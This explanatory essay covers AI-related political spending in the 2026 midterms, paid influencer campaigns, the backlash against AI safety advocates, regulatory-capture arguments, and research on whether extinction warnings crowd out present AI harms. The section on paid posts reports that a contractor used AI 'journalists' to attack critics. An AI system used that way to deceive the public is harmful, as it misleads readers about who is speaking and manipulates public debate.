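Two super PAC networks did most of the AI-related spending in the midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of rules that overrides state laws. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, part of that network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

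*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. The stipulation may matter less than it appears to. For example, if a group had $80 million, half of it barred from elections, and had always planned to spend $40 million on lobbying and public education, it could use the restricted half for that work and spend the rest on campaigns.

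The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. By Stan's slightly higher figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. The side that wanted regulation outspent the other by nearly two to one, but Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is hard to tell from the result what voters thought of regulation. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

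After that, both networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, where it could hardly change the result but might earn goodwill from the winner. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost.

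Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. Their losses are weak evidence about AI, because Republicans were losing close races all over the country. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) shows that the party's main Senate super PAC spent $345 million, with only 3% of it behind winners. Outside spending on House and Senate races totaled about $4 billion by the same tally, and the $79 million from AI super PACs was roughly 2% of that.

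Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Brockman had already backed out of another $25 million donation, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But a super PAC can succeed without winning elections if what happened to Bores deters other legislators from writing AI bills. Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, says that intimidation was the aim. Nobody can count the bills that legislators were too nervous to introduce, but a researcher could check whether state legislators who plan to run for Congress have become less likely to sponsor AI bills than colleagues who don't.

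The results also do not show that voters accept the warnings about extinction. In an exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision, but the question combined the two subjects. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A voter angry about her electricity bill would count towards both figures even if she had never thought about superintelligence.

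Bot Mutiny, summarising Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. An election watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

### Paid posts and creator programmes

Leading the Future has a sister non-profit, Build American AI, which pays for messages on social media. The journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed one of its campaigns in WIRED in May 2026, after a marketing agency tried to recruit her. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, lifestyle influencers in the first phase praised American AI in posts about family routines or productivity. In the second phase, agencies offered deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress as a threat. The excerpts reprinted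 by the Tech Oversight Project (2026) include a suggested script in which the influencer says they have "just learned" that China is trying hard to beat the United States.

The script also differs from the tobacco strategy, because it doesn't dispute that AI could be dangerous. It gives people a different danger to think about, one that calls for faster development instead of slower. It also has an influencer present a paid message as her own recent discovery. One post, to 1.4 million followers, was at first marked as an advertisement without saying who had paid for it. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* noted that a line naming Build American AI appeared later. OpenAI says that it has given no money or other support to Build American AI or Leading the Future, which can be true even though its president is one of Leading the Future's main donors.

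A more serious allegation concerns two accounts on X. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI, and the other, "John Doomer", posed as such a person and posted a picture of an assault rifle. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, connected both accounts to Build American AI, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. If they are right, somebody paid by one side invented a violent extremist on the other, though that person may have been a contractor acting alone. When Johnston found that a contractor for Build American AI was using AI "journalists" to attack critics, Leading the Future said it hadn't known and had ended the arrangement.

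People who warn about AI also pay for publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety groups were sponsoring social media posts, working with influencers such as YouTube star Hank Green, and supporting experienced creators through an eight-week fellowship. A project called Explainable asked donors on the funding site Manifund for money to reach ten million views through more than a hundred small creators. In October the Center for AI Safety (2026) launched three programmes, for online creators, the music industry and Hollywood. It says they are meant to increase public pressure for regulation.

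Some of the money goes to journalism. The Future of Life Institute partly funds the Tarbell Center, which places journalists in newsrooms to cover AI. One Tarbell fellow reported for NBC News on OpenAI's legal threats against non-profit critics, including the institute. Tani (2025) reports in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that NBC added a disclosure after OpenAI complained. Another non-profit close to the safety movement plans to spend $10 million on journalism, according to Tani (2026) in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*.

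The safety groups have announced their programmes more openly than Build American AI announced its own, and nobody has accused them of inventing opponents. But an announcement on a website doesn't tell a video's viewers who paid for it. Both sides could be judged by whether viewers learn who paid and whether the creator was free to disagree.

### Johnston's analysis of the backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was behind the attacks on AI safety advocates that followed Coxon's resignation. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the evaluator METR,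 and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

Every line of attack was already circulating before September and became much more common after Coxon's post. Johnston concludes that an overlapping web of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives did much to spread these attacks. He names Andreessen and Horowitz's venture capital firm and three advocacy groups: Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future.

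Johnston concedes that well-funded groups promote the fear of AI and that any powerful interest deserves suspicion. Some of the heaviest posting came from commentators with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who dismissed the fears as industry hype. Johnston is also a party to the dispute, since his organization, the Midas Project, campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies and he writes as an opponent of the backlash.

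His method can't show how much of the backlash came from the industry. He picked accounts because they were promoting the backlash, and people who work in politics post more than others. Suppose 5,000 people criticised Coxon that month, and 50 of them worked for industry groups and posted 40 times each, while the others posted once. The 50 would be 1% of the critics but would have written 29% of the posts and would fill almost any list of the most active accounts. A similar search for Coxon's most active defenders would probably have turned up the staff of AI safety organisations.

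The sharp rise after 8 September doesn't prove coordination either. Thousands of people post about a football goal in the same minute without having agreed to, and people who read the same newsletters will also use the same phrases. Better evidence would be a shared draft, a payment, or several accounts posting the same unusual wording before it appeared anywhere public. Johnston suspects that someone planted certain tabloid articles, but he relies mostly on timing, shared themes and the accounts' affiliations.

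By this standard, the evidence of coordination is more direct for Coxon's post, because he acknowledged the group chat. But ten people couldn't have produced 170 million views on their own. As Obsolete remarks, if a campaign could manufacture that much attention, the AI industry would have a much better image.

### Who would gain from which rule

Critics accuse AI companies of using warnings about AI risk as marketing and as a route to regulatory capture. They made the marketing charge well before Anthropic planned to sell shares, for example against the 2023 statement on extinction risk (Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*). Marcus thinks such warnings attract investors, while LeCun thinks they terrify the public. LeCun's view gained some support in September 2026, when polls showed more alarm and stock markets fell, partly because of anxiety about AI (Outlook India's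 *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*). But a few days of share prices don't show what investors will pay for Anthropic's shares.

The capture charge depends on the particular rule. These are the main proposals, with the companies and people likely to gain or lose:

| Rule | Likely to gain | Likely to lose | Positions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in leading companies | Large developers, the evaluators | Newcomers to the top tier | Anthropic and OpenAI in favour |
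| Limits on the rate of progress | Whoever is ahead | Close rivals, chip makers | Amodei in favour; Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang against a broad slowdown |
| Restrictions on models that anyone can download | Sellers of closed models | Companies that release or build on open ones | Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia and others against |
| Tighter limits on chips for China | American developers | Nvidia, Chinese developers | Amodei in favour |
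| A national law that overrides state laws | Developers facing strict states | States that want stricter rules | Leading the Future in favour; Amodei against a broad version |

Critics argue that fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones. If evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a company with $40 million would spend half. Dossier, a newsletter that supports the backlash, predicts that such costs would exclude small competitors and leave a cartel. But Amodei's proposal covers only companies at the frontier. A start-up would have to pay only once it trained models as powerful as Anthropic's, and by then it would be spending far more on computers than on evaluators.

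A limit on the rate of progress would help Anthropic more than a fixed ceiling on ability. If Anthropic is six months ahead of a rival and a rule makes every company improve its models at half the usual speed, the rival needs a year to get where Anthropic is today. Under a fixed ceiling, Anthropic would reach the limit first and the rival would then catch up. Amodei asks for limits on the rate, and writes that companies could slow down together "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His reason for changing his mind also happens to suit his company. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. Since then, Anthropic has moved from behind OpenAI to ahead of it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but doesn't think the leading company should decide how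 fast AI advances.

State laws are harder for the capture theory to explain. A company seeking rules to protect itself would usually prefer one national law that it had helped to write, which is what Leading the Future asks for. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei offers his legislative proposals as a minimum and opposes any broad override of other laws. That would leave states free to be stricter with Anthropic. Amodei also wants governments to make the evaluators compulsory, so Truthout's claim that the companies want to regulate themselves doesn't describe his proposals well.

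Trump and his vice president, JD Vance, gave incompatible versions of the charge. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Vance suspected a "Trojan horse" that would protect the largest companies. Anthropic's request for strict rules is evidence of sincerity if the rules would ruin it, but if they would protect it, self-interest would explain the request and answer Trump's question. Vance's version is stronger, at least for the limits on speed.

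The companies that oppose these rules have as much at stake. Huang, who called the warnings "made up", sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. Meta releases models that anyone can download. Their interests explain their positions about as well as Anthropic's explain its position, so motive alone gives no reason to believe one group over the other.

### Warnings that self-interest doesn't explain

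Hinton and Yoshua Bengio do not run AI companies, and both warn of extinction. Yudkowsky wants to halt the research altogether, which would leave Anthropic with no future products to sell. In September Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already advancing too fast. He gave up a job he enjoyed and was not promoting a product.

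Some of Anthropic's sharpest critics share its fears about AI. Before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety published a coalition's statement headed "Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company" (*CAIS Newsroom*). A marketing campaign would be unlikely to include such a statement. The centre also had a reason to keep quiet, because Coefficient Giving, which has funded it, expects much of its future money to depend on two AI companies' stock market listings, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic is racing to build what it warns about. Amodei admits to "a real tension" here, since a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

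A defender of the marketing theory can fairly reply that companies didn't have to invent the fear in order to profit from it. But the theory then explains only why some companies repeat the warnings, not why people warn about AI in the first place, so it gives no reason to doubt Hinton or O'Callahan. In a statement quoted by Truthout, Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said that nobody can really trust anything these billionaires say, but that people should take them seriously when they say that what they are building is dangerous.

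## Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics argue that warnings of extinction, such as Geoffrey Hinton's, may draw attention away from people whom AI is harming now, even if the warnings are sincere. *Nature* made this complaint in the headline of a 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The claim that talk of extinction crowds out present harms could mean that readers worry less about biased software once they hear that AI might kill everyone. It could also mean that researchers and donors drop present harms to work on extinction risk, or that lawmakers neglect discrimination because they are busy with superintelligence. Each of these could happen without the others. For example, a foundation could move its whole budget from research on hiring software to research on runaway AI, and newspaper readers might never notice.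 We therefore can't use an opinion survey to learn about grants, or a count of research papers to learn about laws.

### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument formally before rejecting it. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
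- Technology executives come to dominate policy discussions, where they call for self-regulation.
- AI companies get to frame the public discussion around future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute one of them.

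Swoboda and colleagues dispute both. They accept that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the fear. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries because they already have power, and they usually play down dangers, as tobacco companies did. AI companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

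They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum because someone who starts to worry about one danger from AI may look more closely at the others. But they concede some trade-offs. For example, removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to stop a system from escaping control.

These replies work against the argument as Swoboda and colleagues state it, but their version requires all four effects, when critics need only one that diverts money, staff or time from present harms. Some of the replies also show only that nobody has proved an effect, not that there is none. One member of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

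People with something to gain also use the distraction argument. Nick Clegg said that AI's current problems deserve our full attention when he was a senior executive at Meta, which would lose from rules aimed at powerful open models. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, similarly contrasted "doomsday scenarios" with "tangible" risks. Cohere has at least acted consistently with that view. According to *Whose Safety?*, most AI companies' frameworks for dangerous models have no trigger for discrimination, and Cohere's is one of two exceptions.

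Calling talk of extinction a distraction also assumes that the risk of extinction matters less than present harms. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces much of the quarrel over resources to a disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. People who think this almost impossible will see money spent on it as wasted, while those who think it likely will see a narrow focus on biased algorithms as pointless in the face of a much larger danger. Even if evidence showed that attention had moved away from present harms, people would still disagree about whether the shift was justified.

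### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophic AI risk makes people less concerned about present harms. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others saw five about present harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the style consistent across groups.

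Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines had the effect one would expect on fears of catastrophe. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. Their effect on ratings of present harms was less consistent:

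| Rating of present harms | Scale | Change when first measured | Change in the June repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After a correction for the number of tests, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 just missed the usual threshold, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. The May experiment alone gave some evidence for distraction, but the larger June experiment found no fall, and its figures make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. June participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had seen.

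The article's title slightly overstates these results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

Participants saw five headlines on one occasion, so the experiments can't show what a year of such news would do. Participants could also give both dangers a nine, so asking them which of two causes to give $20 to would be a harder test. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank outcomes or sign a petition, which is closer to such a choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. The experiments also took place more than two years before September 2026, when warnings of extinction filled the news for weeks.

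When people do have to choose between concerns about AI, they seem to find extinction less compelling than others. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

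Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and want the public to demand regulation. They take the danger of extinction seriously, but they recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children instead. They wrote the messages, so the low score may partly reflect weak wording. One unpopular message, about a chatbot therapist, was enough to lower the score of the whole mental health theme. The test also measured which messages persuade people, not whether one message makes them forget another. Still, it suggests that campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk more about present harms.

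The critics' best answer to both studies is that agendas are set mostly by institutions rather than readers. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but point out that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A survey respondent can worry about extinction and present harms at once, but a foundation has to divide a fixed budget between them, and an agency with three engineers has to divide their time.

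### Two research communities that rarely meet

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 AI safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 AI ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers that were not mainly about either subject, which left 6,442. They classified papers with only safety terms as pure safety, those with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and those with both as mixed. They classified each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers together.

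Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one community. If researchers chose co-authors without regard to field, the figure would be roughly half. But it seems to leave out mixed authors, who make up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. The separate rates for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) combine to exactly 83.1% only if collaborations with mixed authors don't count. The study is therefore good evidence that the two communities' most specialised members seldom work together, but the 83.1% figure obscures the large group in between.

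Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the communities, but their underlying table counts authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people hold almost any network of co-authors together, so the 88.1% figure doesn't show that the connection between safety and ethics research is unusually fragile.

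The distance measure is better evidence of a divide. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each community, compared with 21.5% when the community labels are random. Even by this measure, ethics researchers are not a tight group, since only 15.0% of pairs within their community are connected this closely, a smaller share than for pairs across the two communities.

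None of this shows that talk of extinction displaces work on present harms. Dentists and heart surgeons seldom write papers together, but that isn't evidence that surgery takes money from dentistry. Two communities can both grow while remaining separate, and one can take resources from the other even if their members often collaborate.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared what the AI ethics and AI safety communities study. It used 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, many of which came from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Some subjects, such as facial recognition and people's inability to appeal against automated decisions, appeared almost entirely in the ethics papers, while others, such as backdoor attacks and collusion between AI systems, appeared almost entirely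 in the safety papers.

But they also found a good deal of overlap. Both communities study opaque models, misleading benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use, and ways to teach AI systems human values, though often for different purposes. With an opaque model, for example, an ethics researcher might ask whether a rejected loan applicant can get a useful explanation, while a safety researcher might ask whether anyone could detect a dangerous plan inside the model. A method that answered one question might help with the other, so some spending on safety could benefit people whom AI harms now.

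Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to score how far each ethics or safety paper engages with the other field, and personally checked 272 of them. They class 95.4% of papers as "disengagement", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to engage. "Deliberate" is too strong, because the scores don't measure intent. A paper on biased credit scoring may have no reason to mention superintelligence. Outright attacks were rare, at 1.5% of ethics papers and 0.3% of safety papers.

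### Whether safety research has replaced ethics research

To detect displacement, one needs figures over time. The best come from *Whose Safety?*, whose authors, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, are critics of the AI safety community. They used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
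| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| AI ethics papers focused on race | 17 | 69 |

Safety research overtook ethics research, but ethics research still almost quadrupled and grew faster than the conferences did. The share of papers on everything else fell from 95% to 88%, so safety's larger share came from the rest of machine learning rather than from ethics. These figures are more convincing because Silva and Oduro had every reason to report a decline in ethics research if they had found one.

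A critic can still argue that ethics research would have grown even faster without competition from safety. Many doctoral students choose a subject once and keep it for years, and some who chose safety in 2023 might otherwise have chosen fairness. Roytburg and Miller's data could help test this. If authors who wrote about ethics before 2023 switched to safety more often than authors in other fields, that would be a sign of displacement.

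The growth of safety research is also a poor measure of interest in extinction. Of the 2,182 papers that Silva and Oduro counted as safety over the six years, only 28 (1.3%) were mainly about controlling hostile systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. Researchers also publish a lot of work on catastrophe outside these conferences, so the true share is probably higher. Roytburg and Miller define safety even more broadly. Of their safety papers that appear in both datasets, Silva and Oduro counted only 27% as safety, and many of the rest are about ordinary reliability.

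Silva and Oduro have a different complaint, which their data support better. They fear that safety research will become the standard way to judge AI, and that tests will then omit the harms it leaves out. Only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the contrast is partly due to their definitions, which assign most research on social bias to ethics. But they also checked the wording of all 254 papers focused on race, whatever their category, and only three described the harm as a safety issue.

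This omission can do practical harm. Silva and Oduro cite studies in which filters for toxic language, and training meant to align a model, worked badly for minority users, especially speakers of African American English. A team that tests only whether its filter blocks abuse would not notice this problem. In these cases, a measure against one harm causes another, however much funding both communities have.

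### Grants

There is much less evidence on funding. None of these studies totals grants for present harms and for existential risk year by year, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expressly leave funding out, although they say it may be a main cause of the hostility. A few grants can be compared over time. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $200,000 in 2020 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. Both increases came a few months after the statement on extinction risk made headlines.

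Two grantees of one foundation can't represent the field, and a foundation may take a year or more to change course. But ten foundations pledged $500 million for public-interest AI work in 2025, which also doesn't look like a retreat. Funding for work on extinction displaces work on present harms only if the money would otherwise have gone to present harms. That is doubtful for Dustin Moskovitz, the largest donor to AI safety. If he had never worried about AI, more of his money might have gone to malaria prevention, which his foundation also supports, rather than to audits of hiring software.

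The best-documented loss of funding for research on present harms came in 2025, when the US National Science Foundation cancelled grants. Talk of extinction was not the cause, since the administration behind the cancellations was scornful of AI safety too.

### Laws and regulators

Time at a summit is limited, and Britain's 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park gave most of it to extreme risks. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth with harm to society. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits spend more time on warming than on local air pollution. That focus is reasonable, but national governments then need to deal with the other harms.

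Some policymakers had heard the warnings about extinction and still gave priority to present harms, at least at first. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. A House of Lords inquiry called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The inquiry also said that catastrophe could not be ruled out.

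The evidence has since become less reassuring. Newsom's veto is now weak evidence, because in September 2025 he signed a different law on the most advanced models, and New York followed with its own. *Whose Safety?* presents both laws as signs that governments now prioritize catastrophic risks. But a new law on one subject doesn't show that governments are neglecting another. Showing neglect would require comparing the number of bills on discrimination, surveillance and deepfakes before and after 2023, and none of these studies does.

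The critics' best examples are the British and American government institutes that test AI. Both have limited staff, and when they changed course in 2025, both kept extreme risks on the agenda and dropped at least some work on discrimination.

Fear of extinction is still an unlikely reason for the American change, since the administration that made it also cancelled the science grants. A critic could answer that a respectable security agenda made the change easier, because the government could drop fairness without closing the institute. The internal debates over these decisions might show whether this is true.

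Enforcement would be a better test than legislation. A legislature can easily pass more bills if nobody has to carry them out, but an investigator who spends a month on a frontier model can't spend it on a landlord's screening software. A researcher could compare how many AI discrimination cases an agency opened, and how many staff worked on them, before and after it took on catastrophic risks, then do the same over that period for agencies that never took on such work. If discrimination cases fell only at the agencies that took on catastrophic risks, that would be strong evidence of crowding out.
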